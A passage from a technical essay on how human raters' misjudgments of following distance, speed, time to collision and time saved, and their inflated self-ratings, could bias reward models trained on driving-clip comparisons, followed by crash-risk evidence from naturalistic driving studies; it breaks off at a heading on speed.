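Taieb-Maimon and Shinar also asked their drivers to estimate the gap aloud in seconds, metres and car lengths. Estimates in metres and car lengths were much lower than those in seconds, and closer to the actual gap. Shinar and Shaham (2003), in *Benefits of a Moving Point-of-Light (POL)*, add that the estimates varied least from driver to driver when given in car lengths and most when given in seconds. They suggest that drivers can compare a gap with the cars they see on the road, but have to remember how long a second or a metre is.

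Several studies, including Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar's *Effects of an in-vehicle collision avoidance warning system* (2002), found that drivers overestimate their headway. Shinar took part in much of this work, but Stam's experiment provides separate evidence. Stam had drivers follow a car at 80, 100 and 120 km/h and told them which headway to keep, sometimes in seconds and sometimes as the equivalent distance in metres.

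| Headway requested | Average kept when told in seconds | Average kept when told in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.86 s | 1.41 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.13 s | 1.99 s |
| 2.0 s | 1.52 s | 2.40 s |

On average, drivers kept gaps 20% too short when the target was in seconds and 31% too long when it was in metres. The pattern was the same on the road and in the simulator, although the error for targets in metres was larger in the simulator. Individual drivers differed greatly. At 120 km/h, one driver who was told to keep a 1-second gap came within 3.6 m of the car in front. When told to keep 67 m, which is 2 seconds at that speed, the same driver dropped back to an estimated 400 m.

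Raters comparing two clips side by side do not have to estimate seconds or metres, so a rater who merely mislabels gaps may still rank them correctly. The error matters if the rater is applying a rule. If an engineer told raters to prefer cars that keep a headway of at least 2 seconds, raters who judge seconds as Stam's drivers did would accept 1.52 seconds. In the car-following example with k = 2, that shift makes a crash about 2.6 times as likely, the same effect as perceiving only 38% of the risk. Writing the rule in metres would push the car towards a longer gap instead, but a fixed distance gives a different headway at every speed. Computing the headway from the recorded positions and speeds avoids both errors. Training, which Taieb-Maimon investigated in *Learning headway estimation in driving* (2007), also reduces them.

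Drivers also misjudge stopping distances. *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (AA, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 10,000 drivers how far a car travels at 20 mph (32 km/h) before its driver starts to brake. Their average answer was 19 m, but the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, gives 6 m. For the braking itself, respondents gave 25 m, according to Carwow's *Think you're leaving enough space?* (2026), and the Code again gives 6 m. Yet a third of the drivers did not know or ignored the two-second rule for following distance.

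The first answer is less wrong than it looks, because 19 m at 20 mph corresponds to a reaction time of 2.1 seconds, within the range Hutchinson gives for decisions in traffic. The Code's 6 m allows only 0.67 seconds. The braking answer, however, implies a car with very weak brakes. People can thus have cautious beliefs about stopping distances and still follow too closely, so asking raters about stopping distances is a poor way to predict which clips they will prefer.

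### Distance and time to collision

Saffarian, de Winter and Senders (2015), in *Measuring drivers’ visual information needs during braking*, also found errors on the cautious side. They asked 24 licensed drivers to stop a simulated car at marked positions on the road. In half of the trials, the screen went blank when the car was a set time away from the target. When it went blank 6 seconds or more away, drivers stopped too early and at more variable positions than when they could see. In a separate test, the drivers underestimated distances by 70%.

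That figure is probably too large for real roads. Shinar and Shaham report that people in natural settings typically underestimate distances between 3 and 90 m, but that their estimates grow almost in proportion to the real distance. A projected image also lacks some of the depth cues of a real road.

Saffarian and colleagues suggest that the error works as a safety mechanism because hazards look closer than they are. They cite a formula published by Gilinsky in 1951:

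d = A·D/(A + D)

D is the real distance, d is the perceived distance, and A is the greatest distance the person can perceive. If A were 60 m, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, a real gap of 60 m would look like 30 m, and a real gap of 120 m would look like 40 m.

Both gaps look shorter than they are, which should make a driver cautious and lead them to brake early. But a rater comparing the gaps sees a difference of only 10 m instead of 60 m and so undervalues the longer one, which can weaken their preference for the safer clip. Which effect is larger depends on how the rater's sense of danger changes with perceived distance, which Saffarian and colleagues did not measure.

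People also misjudge time to collision when it is long. In a typical experiment, they watch a film of an approach to a junction or an object. The film stops, and they estimate when they would have arrived. Their estimates are quite accurate when 2 or 3 seconds remain, but beyond that they increasingly underestimate the time. Someone who is 8 seconds from a junction may think they are only 5 or 6 seconds away.

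One explanation is that drivers judge closing time from the image in the eye. As a vehicle approaches, its image grows, and the size of the image divided by its rate of growth equals the time to collision. In principle, the driver does not need to know the distance or the speed. A car 1.8 m wide and 60 m away fills an angle of about 0.03 radians. If the closing speed is 20 m/s, the angle grows by about 0.01 radians per second, and 0.03 divided by 0.01 gives 3 seconds. At 180 m and the same closing speed, the collision is 9 seconds away, but the image grows only a ninth as fast, so its growth is much harder to detect.

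Researchers dispute whether drivers use this ratio. Saffarian and colleagues cite findings that the accuracy of estimates depends on the closing speed and on the size of the object, neither of which should matter if people perceived the ratio directly. People may instead judge distance and speed separately and combine them, in which case errors in either would carry over into the estimate.

Drivers waiting to turn across oncoming traffic refuse safe gaps when they underestimate the time until the next car arrives. Raters who make the same error would favour a car that waits too long at junctions and brakes too early for distant obstacles. They should be more reliable about the most urgent situations, because their estimates are good when only 2 or 3 seconds remain.

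Raters' errors may depend on the viewpoint of the clip. The two-dimensional simulator used by Bıyık and Sadigh, for example, shows traffic from above, so gaps appear to scale and approaching cars do not grow on screen. Raters must judge danger from the movement of small shapes, and measurements taken from the driver's seat may not predict their errors. Changing the viewpoint would not correct their beliefs about how large a safe gap is.

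### Misjudged speed

Ju and Wallraven (2023), in *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, used a task closer to a lay rater's work. They showed 78 students seven two-minute videos, filmed from cars on the Nürburgring race track in Germany, with the speedometers covered. The students used a joystick to rate the driving continuously, for risk in the first round and speed in the second. After each round, they picked the videos at the two extremes.

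The students' speed ratings followed the real speed fairly well within each video, but the students were poor at picking the fastest video. The most students, 35, chose one with an average speed of 139 km/h, only the fifth fastest of the seven. The car in it overtook six others, more than in any other video. Only 27 students chose the fastest video, at 161 km/h. The students seem to have judged speed partly by how the car moved relative to other cars.

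The moment-by-moment ratings fit this explanation. Students overestimated the speed most when the car was overtaking in a bend, and underestimated it most on straights where the car in front was pulling away. Ju and Wallraven put real and rated speed on a common scale from 0 to 1 within each video, so the result shows when students misjudged the speed but not by how many km/h.

In all seven videos, perceived risk peaked in a bend with another car close ahead and getting closer, whereas speed peaked on the straights. The students may have been right, because a bend taken at the limit of grip can be more dangerous than a fast straight. However, the video with the second-lowest average speed received 22 votes for most dangerous, and 24 students thought it was the slowest. Racing is very different from commuting, but a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to penalize closing in on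 other cars much more heavily than speed.

Lay raters also lack some of the information a driver has. Ju and Wallraven cite earlier findings that people underestimate speed when they have no speedometer and when the central part of their view is restricted. Both conditions can apply to a clip in a small window on a laptop. If a rater thinks a car is 20% slower than it is, its headway seems 25% longer, because headway is the gap divided by speed. A rater who wanted a headway of 2.0 seconds would then accept 1.6 seconds. Printing the speed on the clip would be easy and would remove much of this error.

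### No felt risk above a certain headway

In the car-following example, raters perceived a fixed fraction of the risk at every headway. Simulator studies suggest that drivers instead report almost no change in risk as the gap shrinks, until it falls below a certain value and the reported risk rises steeply.

*The influence of time headway on subjective driver states* (Siebert, Oehl and Pfister, 2014) describes and extends a 2010 experiment in which Lewis-Evans and colleagues found this threshold effect. In the 2010 experiment, forty people drove behind another car at 50 km/h with fixed headways from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds. They could steer but not change their speed, and after each drive they rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort on seven-point scales. The ratings hardly changed between 4.0 and 2.0 seconds, then worsened at shorter headways. When the drivers controlled their own speed and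 followed as closely as they found comfortable, their headway averaged 1.78 seconds.

Siebert and colleagues repeated the test with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h and found a threshold at all three speeds. They then measured it more precisely in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following* (2017) by lengthening or shortening the headway in steps of 0.1 seconds until the participant reported a change. Thresholds differed between people, but one person's threshold did not differ significantly with speed. It was also about the same whether the participant or a system controlled the distance.

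The curve may flatten because drivers don't notice that risk keeps falling as the gap grows, or because they notice but have no way to express it. In the car-following example, if a headway of 2.0 seconds carries a one in a million risk, a headway of 4.0 seconds carries a risk of about one in 55 million. A perfectly calibrated driver might give both the lowest score on a seven-point scale.

The threshold is also relevant to an old dispute about how drivers choose a gap. Gerald Wilde argued that drivers aim for a level of risk above zero and adjust their driving to maintain it. Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala argued that drivers normally feel no risk and act to keep it that way. Siebert and colleagues think the threshold supports Näätänen and Summala. If they are right, the car-following formula is wrong to assume that raters weigh small risks against small conveniences, and dividing a fitted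 weight by a single number b would not correct their answers.

A rater who feels no risk in either of two clips would choose on other grounds, such as progress, and so would tend to pick the shorter gap. If every rater prefers the shorter of two gaps until it falls below their own threshold, the majority will favour a gap equal to the median threshold, and the comparisons will contain no information about how much safer a longer gap would be.

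A median threshold between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds might be acceptable on a dry road, but other conditions require more room. If the car ahead brakes normally, the follower mainly needs a headway longer than the reaction time, so a constant headway at all speeds makes sense. If the car ahead hits something and stops almost instantly, the follower also needs room for its whole braking distance. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², that adds 1 second of headway at 50 km/h and 3 seconds at 150 km/h, so the same threshold offers much less protection at the higher speed.

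White and Jeffery's motorway measurements from 1980 showed that drivers also followed more closely when fog cut visibility below 200 m. At 150 m, about 30% of vehicles were within 2 seconds of the one ahead, about 2.5 times the share in clear weather. Drivers may understandably want to keep the tail lights ahead in view, but raters with the same habit would teach a car to follow more closely in fog, when it should leave a longer gap.

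### The time-saving bias

Raters can also misjudge the benefit of driving fast. The time saved over a distance D by increasing speed from V1 to V2 is

t = D·(1/V1 − 1/V2)

Speeding up from 50 to 60 km/h cuts a 10 km journey from 12 minutes to 10. Speeding up from 110 to 120 km/h saves only about 27 seconds, because the journey already takes less than 5.5 minutes at 110 km/h.

People tend to underestimate the saving at low speeds and overestimate it at high ones. The psychologist Ola Svenson found that their answers roughly follow a different formula, which Peer (2010), in *Exploring the time-saving bias*, reproduces:

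t = c·D·(V2 − V1)/V2

Peer's worked example implies that the constant c is about 1 minute per kilometre. With that value, people would expect to save 1 minute 40 seconds in the first case, slightly less than the actual saving, and 50 seconds in the second, nearly twice the actual saving. In one of Svenson's studies, people preferred a road improvement that raised the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over one that raised it from 30 to 40 km/h. Over 10 km, the first saves about 3 minutes and the second saves 5.

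Peer gave 79 drivers eight written problems. The drivers underestimated by 8% the time a truck would save by speeding up from 40 km/h, by 15% the saving for a train starting at 20 km/h, and by 24% the saving for a tractor starting at 10 km/h. The exception was a problem about a cheetah speeding up from 50 km/h over 100 m, where they overestimated the saving by 16%. The cheetah's run takes only about 7 seconds, so that result may not apply well to road journeys. The drivers made the same kind of error when they estimated distances or required speeds. The speeds they thought they needed to arrive on time were 9 to 12% too high.

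At high speeds the bias clearly encourages faster driving. A rater who overestimates the time saved by a factor of 1.8 makes the same trade-off as one who values time correctly but perceives only 55% of the risk. At low speeds the bias can encourage either slower or faster driving. A rater may see little point in a car going from 30 to 40 km/h because they underestimate how much time it saves. But a driver who is trying to reach an appointment on time may, for the same reason, choose a speed well above the one needed. In an earlier study, Peer found that drivers with a stronger bias named much higher speeds as necessary for arriving on time.

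A clip of a few seconds does not show when the car would arrive, so raters have to guess how much time the extra speed would save. An engineer can calculate the journey time for each manoeuvre and show it beside the clip. This would correct the raters' estimates and still let them decide how much a minute matters to them.

### Errors by direction

The table shows how each error would likely affect a learned objective if raters judge clips the way participants in these experiments judged traffic.

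| Error or habit | Direction | Driving choice it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway seems longer than it is | Too bold | Following distance, and the room left when moving in front of another car |
| No felt risk above a headway threshold | Too bold where a safe gap is longer than the threshold | Following distance in fog, on wet roads and at high speed |
| Shorter gaps behind trucks | Probably too bold | Following distance behind large vehicles |
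| Speed seems lower when the car ahead pulls away or the speedometer is hidden | Too bold | Speed on open roads |
| Time saved at high speed seems larger than it is | Too bold | Motorway speed and overtaking |
| Time to collision seems shorter than it is, beyond about 3 seconds | Too cautious | Turning across oncoming traffic, and braking for distant obstacles |
| Speed seems higher when overtaking in a bend | Too cautious | Speed while passing other vehicles |
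| Distance in metres seems shorter than it is | Mixed: gaps look small, but so does the benefit of extra room | When to start braking, and the choice between two long gaps |
| Time saved at low speed seems smaller than it is | Mixed: progress seems worth less, but arriving on time seems to need more speed | Speed in towns |

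## Surveys of how drivers rate their own skill and safety

In surveys, most drivers rate themselves as safer and more skilled than other drivers. Someone who believes this may treat their own habits as the standard for good driving, and so prefer a clip of a car that follows as closely as they do. But a reward model learns from people's judgments of another car, so these self-ratings matter for reward learning only if people who overrate their own driving also misjudge what they see in a clip.

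### Svenson's survey and its replication

In the best-known survey, published in 1981, Ola Svenson asked 161 people, about half in the United States and half in Sweden, to rank either their driving safety or their driving skill against the other participants. Among the Americans, 88% rated themselves safer than the median participant and 93% rated themselves more skilled. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%. Each percentage comes from only about 40 people, because each participant answered only one question.

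Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (*We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, 2023) repeated the survey with 1,203 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data. Each worker rated both how safe and how skilled they were compared with other drivers in their state, using one of three randomly assigned scales.

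| Scale | Above average in safety | Above average in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ten percentile bands, close to Svenson's scale | 93% | 91% |
| Percentile bands with an added option, "50% (average)" | 91% | 78% |
| Seven points from far below to far above average | 81% | 75% |

The 78% is lower than the 91% mainly because 15% of the respondents who could choose "average" did so. Only 7% rated their skill below average. People also tend to rate themselves above average in areas other than driving. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) reports a large effect across 124 articles. Engineers often pay online workers to supply preference labels, so Koppel's participants resemble the lay raters who might compare driving clips.

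### Safer than the mean

Although at most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, far more than half can be safer than the mean. Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?*, shows this with crash records. Of 29,531 drivers in Connecticut, 89% had no crash between 1931 and 1933. Elvik estimates that these drivers could each expect 0.110 crashes over three years, below the overall mean of 0.126, because a few drivers with several crashes pull the mean up. Across 11 datasets, between about 60% and 90% of drivers were estimated to have fewer expected crashes than the mean.

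The 89% is probably too high because the method gives every crash-free driver the same estimate, even though some are dangerous drivers who were lucky. If true crash rates follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption for such data, the Connecticut figures imply that about 64% of drivers were safer than the mean.

This objection does not apply to Svenson's survey or the two percentile scales, because they compare people with the median. It could still explain some answers on the seven-point scale, where people may have understood "average" as the mean.

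### Reasonable claims to be above the median

In *Overconfidence?*, Benoît and Dubra (2007) raise an objection that holds even when drivers compare themselves with the median. Drivers don't know exactly how safe they are and have to infer it from experience. Suppose that in some period a third of drivers have an 80% chance of causing a crash, a third have a 40% chance and a third have none, and that nobody knows which group they belong to. At the end of the period, 60% of drivers have caused no crash. By Bayes' rule, each of them has a 5 in 9 chance of belonging to the safest third. All 60% can therefore reasonably rate themselves above the median, even though some of them are wrong.

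Real drivers seem to treat their own driving records as evidence of their skill. Groeger and Grande, in *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, found that among over 300 drivers, those who had driven more without crashes or penalties rated themselves more highly.

Such reasoning can explain only some high self-ratings. If a group's beliefs are reasonable, the chances its members give themselves of being in the safest 30% must average 30%. If everyone who claims to be there thinks it at least 50% likely, no more than 60% of the group can make the claim. In general, under this assumption, the share of people who place themselves in a top band can be at most twice the share that band contains. Benoît and Dubra find that Svenson's Swedish answers stay within this limit but the American ones do not. For example, half of the Americans placed themselves in the safest 20%, where the limit is 40%.

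The same test works on the answers that Koppel and colleagues collected:

| Claimed place | Limit | Safety, ten bands | Safety, with "average" option | Skill, ten bands | Skill, with "average" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 20% | 18% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Top 20% | 40% | 46% | 43% | 35% | 26% |
| Top 30% | 60% | 71% | 69% | 61% | 52% |
| Top 40% | 80% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 68% |

The safety ratings exceed the limit on both scales, by up to 11 percentage points. The skill ratings stay within it, except for a one-point excess that could easily be chance. So the survey is some evidence that people overrate their safety, but much weaker evidence than the headline figure of over 90% suggests.

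Even that evidence depends on what people meant by their answers. Benoît and Dubra prove that any pattern of answers can be reasonable if people report the average of their beliefs about their skill rather than the level they are more likely than not to reach. Koppel's participants, who were online workers with an average age of 40, also compared themselves with all the drivers in their state, and as a group they might really be safer than those drivers.

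Comparing people's beliefs with their actual rank is a better test of overconfidence than using ratings alone. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) did this with easy quizzes in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* They let 129 people choose between a 50% chance of winning $10 and a bet that paid $10 if they scored in the top 30%. If everyone's beliefs were accurate, at most 60% would bet on themselves, and 52% did. But only a third of those who bet on themselves scored in the top 30%, when at least half should have. In a second experiment, 74 people gave themselves an average chance of 67% of finishing in the top half, when the average should have been about 50%. People can therefore pass a test based on ratings alone and still be overconfident.

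Few driving surveys collect the data needed to compare drivers' self-ratings with their actual skill or safety. Elvik notes that none of the studies that asked drivers how safe they were also collected those drivers' crash records. Groeger and Grande came closer by having an instructor assess over 100 of their drivers, and found that self-ratings were unrelated to actual ability.

### Different definitions of good driving

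If one driver values alertness and another values smooth braking, both can be above the median by their own standard, because each ranks the same drivers in a different order.

*I am a better driver than you think* (Roy and Liersch, 2013) reports four experiments on how drivers rate their own skill, with more than 600 Californian students. In the first, students placed themselves at the 70th percentile on average but expected other people to place them about 5 points lower. They scored themselves 81 out of 100 on the driving skill they considered most important and 63 on the least important. Many also accepted that other people might be right. Of the 44 students in the last experiment who expected others to rate them lower, only 20 thought that their own rating alone was correct.

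To test how much the definition matters, the researchers gave some students a ten-point description of good driving by the National Safety Council, a US non-profit. Students who had to use the description expected others to rate them 1.3 points lower than they rated themselves, compared with 5.4 points in the control group. Students who only read it expected a gap of 5.0 points. An engineer who gives raters written safety criteria should therefore tell them to apply the criteria, since they may otherwise use their own.

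Students who used the ten-point description placed themselves at the 69th percentile, and the control group placed themselves at the 72nd, a difference that could be chance. Students' private definitions of driving skill seem to explain only a small part of their high self-ratings, although even a ten-point description leaves room for interpretation. Roy and Liersch did not measure the students' actual skill, so they could not tell how many of them were wrong.

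### Hard tasks

People tend to rate themselves below average at difficult things, a finding that Justin Kruger reported in 1999 and Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) replicated in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*. According to Roy, Liersch and Broomell (2013), in *People believe that they are prototypically good or bad*, Kruger's participants thought they were above average at driving and cycling but below average at juggling and programming.

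One explanation is that people think about how well they do something and neglect how well everyone else does it. This can happen with the median as easily as with the mean, so the objection still applies. The drivers' answers are still incorrect, but on this explanation their error is about other drivers' skill. A driver who correctly judges their own driving to be competent, but forgets that most other drivers are competent too, may have no trouble choosing the safer of two clips.

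Raters may not rate themselves modestly on difficult manoeuvres such as an emergency swerve. In a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, most people who faced a hard quiz with real money at stake preferred to have a die roll decide whether they got a bonus, rather than having to score in the top half. When Protte (2025) repeated the experiment online in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, nearly three-quarters preferred the quiz.

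### Self-reports and measured behaviour

*Is safety in the eye of the beholder?* (Useche, Faus and Alonso, 2022) reviewed 19 studies of how road users see themselves and others. Road users generally described their own behaviour as safer than others described it. But most of the studies checked these descriptions only against the opinions of other road users, which may be no more accurate.

A few studies in the review measured behaviour directly. In British field experiments, drivers who reported higher speeds tended to drive faster, but fast drivers understated their normal speed and slow drivers overstated theirs. In a Dutch simulator study of 88 drivers, people who described their style as careful, risky or angry drove that way, but those who described it as anxious did not. Drivers have some idea of how they drive, but they can fail to recognise their own style when a car reproduces it.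 A fast driver who thinks their speed is nearly normal may see nothing unusual in a clip of a car going just as fast.

*Drivers' assessment of their own driving ability* reports a postal survey of about 1,300 Swedes who had held a licence for two years or less. Those who rated their skill more highly had a less defensive driving style. If they also preferred that style in other cars, their comparisons would push the reward model towards shorter gaps. But less defensive driving could come from a higher risk tolerance as well as from misjudged risk.

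A rater watching a clip is in some ways more like a passenger than a driver. Useche and colleagues include an experiment with 96 people in which drivers chose faster speeds and took more risks than passengers. Confidence in one's own skill may therefore affect comparisons less than it affects driving, unless the rater imagines being at the wheel.

### How safe an automated car must be

People who rate their own driving highly also demand more of automated cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found this in three preregistered studies with 4,566 people, reported in *How safe is safe enough?* In the first study, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. The question compares people with the mean crash rate, so skewed crash rates could explain part of the answer. But under the gamma assumption, the median driver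 in the Connecticut data would have only about 36% fewer crashes than the mean.

Only 11% of participants would ride in an automated car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and those who rated their own safety more highly required a safer car. The second study, with 896 Americans, used percentiles and found the same pattern. Its median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

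In the third study, the researchers tested whether people demand such safe automated cars because they rate their own driving highly. They told about half of 1,925 online workers that most people overrate themselves, which lowered those workers' self-ratings from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. These workers then accepted less safe human drivers, but the level of safety they demanded from automated cars did not fall significantly, so overconfidence may not be the main reason for that demand. People also wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers before they would ride in them, perhaps because they distrust algorithms or dislike giving up control.

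A rater who demands a very safe car will not necessarily teach it to be cautious. The participants set a standard for a car's overall safety and did not judge any particular manoeuvre. Someone can want a car to have 90% fewer crashes and still prefer a 1-second gap in a clip because they believe the gap is safe. In the car-following example, this rater has a high C and a low b, so the learned headway could be too long or too short.

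### Measuring whether raters misjudge other drivers

A high self-rating alone does not show that a person misjudges other drivers' manoeuvres. The rating may be correct, or the person may have their own definition of good driving. They may also overrate their own driving but judge other drivers accurately.

To show that raters misjudge risk, researchers would need clips of other drivers' manoeuvres whose objective risk they can estimate from crash data or simulation. Raters would have to estimate each manoeuvre's probability of ending in a crash, because their preferences alone cannot separate b from C. A rater's b for a manoeuvre would be their estimate divided by the objective risk. If b were lower among people with high self-ratings, a short questionnaire would help engineers predict whose comparisons favour driving that is too risky. If b and self-ratings were unrelated, self-ratings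 would not help correct a reward model, even if most raters misjudged the clips.

Researchers could tell half of the raters that an average driver is at the wheel and ask the other half to imagine driving the car themselves. If only the second half underestimated the risk of short gaps, the error would come from confidence in their own skill, and clearer instructions might remove much of it. If both halves underestimated the risk equally, the cause would more likely be a mistaken belief about the gaps.

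## Crash records and recorded everyday driving

To measure the objective risk of a 1-second headway, researchers would have to divide the number of crashes at that headway by the amount of driving people do at it. Police crash reports rarely include the headway in the seconds before impact, and police don't record uneventful driving. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes also go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

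### Recording ordinary drivers

Some researchers instead fit cameras and sensors to people's cars and let them drive as usual. In the 100-Car Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute did this for a year with commuters around Washington, D.C. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) describe the equipment in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. Five camera views covered the driver's face, the driver's hands and the car's surroundings. Radar behind the number plates measured the distance to vehicles in front and behind, and other sensors recorded acceleration, location and lane position. Drivers could also press a button when something unusual happened.

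Nobody could watch all the video, so software flagged moments such as braking at 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²) or more, or at 0.5 g with 4 seconds or less to collision. Analysts reviewed more than 110,000 of these moments and found 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, so a slow bump against a barrier could count. In a near-crash, someone avoided a crash only by braking, steering or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits.

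The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) used the same approach at six American sites. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 3,545 participants, 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes. The definition of a crash includes leaving the road with even one tyre. *A Machine Learning Framework for Automated Accident Detection Based on Multimodal Sensors*, which drew on more than 5.5 million recorded trips, reports that the cars carried forward radar, four video cameras, accelerometers and GPS.

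### Computing an odds ratio

To estimate how dangerous a condition such as drowsiness is, analysts compare how often it appears before crashes with how often it appears in ordinary driving. The 100-Car analysts used 17,344 randomly chosen stretches of about six seconds each as their sample of ordinary driving.

| | Crashes | Random stretches of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver drowsy | 14 | 599 |
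| Driver not drowsy | 55 | 16,745 |

The odds that the driver was drowsy were 14 to 55 (0.255) in crashes and 599 to 16,745 (0.036) in ordinary driving, which gives an odds ratio of 7.12. Because crashes are rare, this is nearly the same as the ratio of the risks, so drivers were about seven times as likely to crash in a given stretch of driving when they were drowsy. Drowsiness may not have caused the whole difference, since people are often drowsy at night, when the roads are also dark.

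With only 14 crashes in the top row, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 12.9.

### Near-crashes as substitutes for crashes

Near-crashes are about eleven times as common as crashes in the 100-Car data, so including them gives analysts far more events. Guo and colleagues computed odds ratios for five conditions with and without near-crashes.

| Condition | Crashes only (95% interval) | Crashes and near-crashes (95% interval) |
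|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling or reading | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Road surface not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Rain, fog, snow or sleet | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Darkness, dusk or dawn | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

The combined estimates are all lower and more precise. Guo and colleagues conclude that a condition that looks dangerous in the combined data is at least as dangerous as the estimate suggests.

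The two columns differ because the number of near-crashes per crash varies by condition. Drowsy drivers had 7 near-crashes for each crash, and other drivers had 12. A near-crash requires somebody to react in time, which a drowsy driver is less likely to do. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead where the analysts coded the driver's reaction, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes.

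Road surface also matters for following distance. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers had one crash for every 42 near-crashes on dry roads, but one for every 7 on wet, snowy, icy or muddy roads. An engineer who gave every near-crash the same weight would therefore underrate the danger of following closely on those slippery roads. Lay raters may well make the same error if the headway above which they feel no risk is the same in all conditions.

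SHRP2 results pose a more serious problem for near-crashes. In *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020) calculated how often drivers of different ages had events that were their own fault.

| Age | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 23.5 | 185.2 |
| 20–24 | 17.9 | 156.8 |
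| 35–54 | 3.9 | 103.2 |
| 70 and over | 23.1 | 73.0 |

The oldest drivers had the lowest rate of near-crashes but crashed about six times as often as middle-aged drivers. Combining the two kinds of event hides this difference almost completely, because near-crashes make up most of the total. Near-crashes can therefore make a higher-risk group look safer, not just understate its risk, and the consistent pattern that Guo and colleagues found for five conditions may not hold for others.

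The number of near-crashes also depends on how analysts identify them. For SHRP2 drivers aged 35 to 54, Megariotis's *Rear-end Crash Analysis Using SHRP2 Naturalistic Driving Database* reports 3.2 rear-end near-crashes per million miles, while Seacrist and colleagues, using a larger release of the data, report 72.5.

Even so, near-crashes carry some information about crashes. In the 100-Car Study, each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. Near-crashes seem most useful for comparing similar manoeuvres in similar conditions, where the number of near-crashes per crash is less likely to vary.

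### Glances away from the road

*The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used the 100-Car recordings to study where drivers were looking. Glances away from the road ahead that totalled more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, while brief glances to check the surroundings lowered it. These figures combine crashes and near-crashes, so the effect of long glances on crashes alone could be larger.

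A long glance away from the road removes the protection that headway gives. If the car ahead brakes hard just as the driver looks away for 2 seconds, the driver uses up a 2.0-second headway before starting to react.

An automated car does not look away from the road, so its risk at a given headway may be lower than a person's. A planner that relies on crash rates measured on human drivers could therefore keep a longer gap than it needs to avoid hitting the car ahead. Those rates would still be relevant to the risk of being hit from behind, because the driver following may be looking at a phone.

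### Crash risk by following distance

Radar continuously records the gap to the car in front, but drivers rarely hit that car, so good estimates of how much crash risk changes from one headway to the next are hard to find. The 100-Car Study recorded 15 crashes in conflicts with a vehicle ahead. Divided among five ranges of headway, they would average three per range.

SHRP2 offers some indirect evidence. Megariotis counted 39 rear-end crashes among novice teenage drivers and 5 among experienced adults who drove nearly the same total distance. In the crashes with usable radar data, the median teenager started braking with 0.63 seconds left to collision and the median adult with 1.88 seconds. In near-crashes, teenagers were an average of 9.0 m from the car ahead when they braked, and adults were 13.7 m away. Short gaps could explain part of the teenagers' higher crash rate, but so could slow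 reactions.

The most direct figure comes from a weaker source, *DriveCam Studies Role of Following Distance in Rear-End Collisions* (Automotive Fleet, 2008), which reports an analysis by DriveCam, a company that sells driver monitoring to commercial fleets. Cases in which monitored drivers hit the vehicle ahead were almost three times as common at following distances below 2 seconds as at longer ones. The article doesn't report the number of crashes or, more importantly, how much the drivers drove at each distance.

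Without that measure, the comparison can't show how dangerous close following is. In *Investigating speed-safety association*, road detectors recorded an average of 20% of vehicles less than 2 seconds behind the one ahead. If DriveCam's drivers spent 20% of their time that close, a threefold difference in crashes would make close following 12 times as dangerous. But Treiterer and Nemeth reported in 1970 that about 70% of headways on an American interstate were below 2 seconds. If DriveCam's drivers followed that closely 70% of the time, close following would be only 1.3 times as dangerous.

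Physics can fill some of the gap. In Hutchinson's test, both cars brake equally hard, and the follower crashes if its driver's reaction time is longer than the headway. Suppose reaction times follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution with a median of 1.1 seconds. If the slowest 5% of reactions take at least 1.96 seconds, the follower crashes in 31% of such events at a headway of 1.31 seconds and in 4.4% at 2.0 seconds, a sevenfold difference. If the slowest 5% take at least 1.66 seconds, the figures are 24% and 0.8%, a 29-fold difference.

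The earlier car-following example assumed a fourfold difference between these two headways. The crash data do not confirm that or rule it out, and the calculation from physics is very sensitive to a few slow reactions that are hard to measure. Simulators can help measure them. *Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation*, for instance, had the lead car brake at 3, 5 or 8 m/s² and modelled the probability of a rear-end crash from the headway and the driver's phone use. Engineers can measure an automated car's reaction time directly, but they still need road data on how often the car ahead brakes that hard.

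### Crash risk by speed

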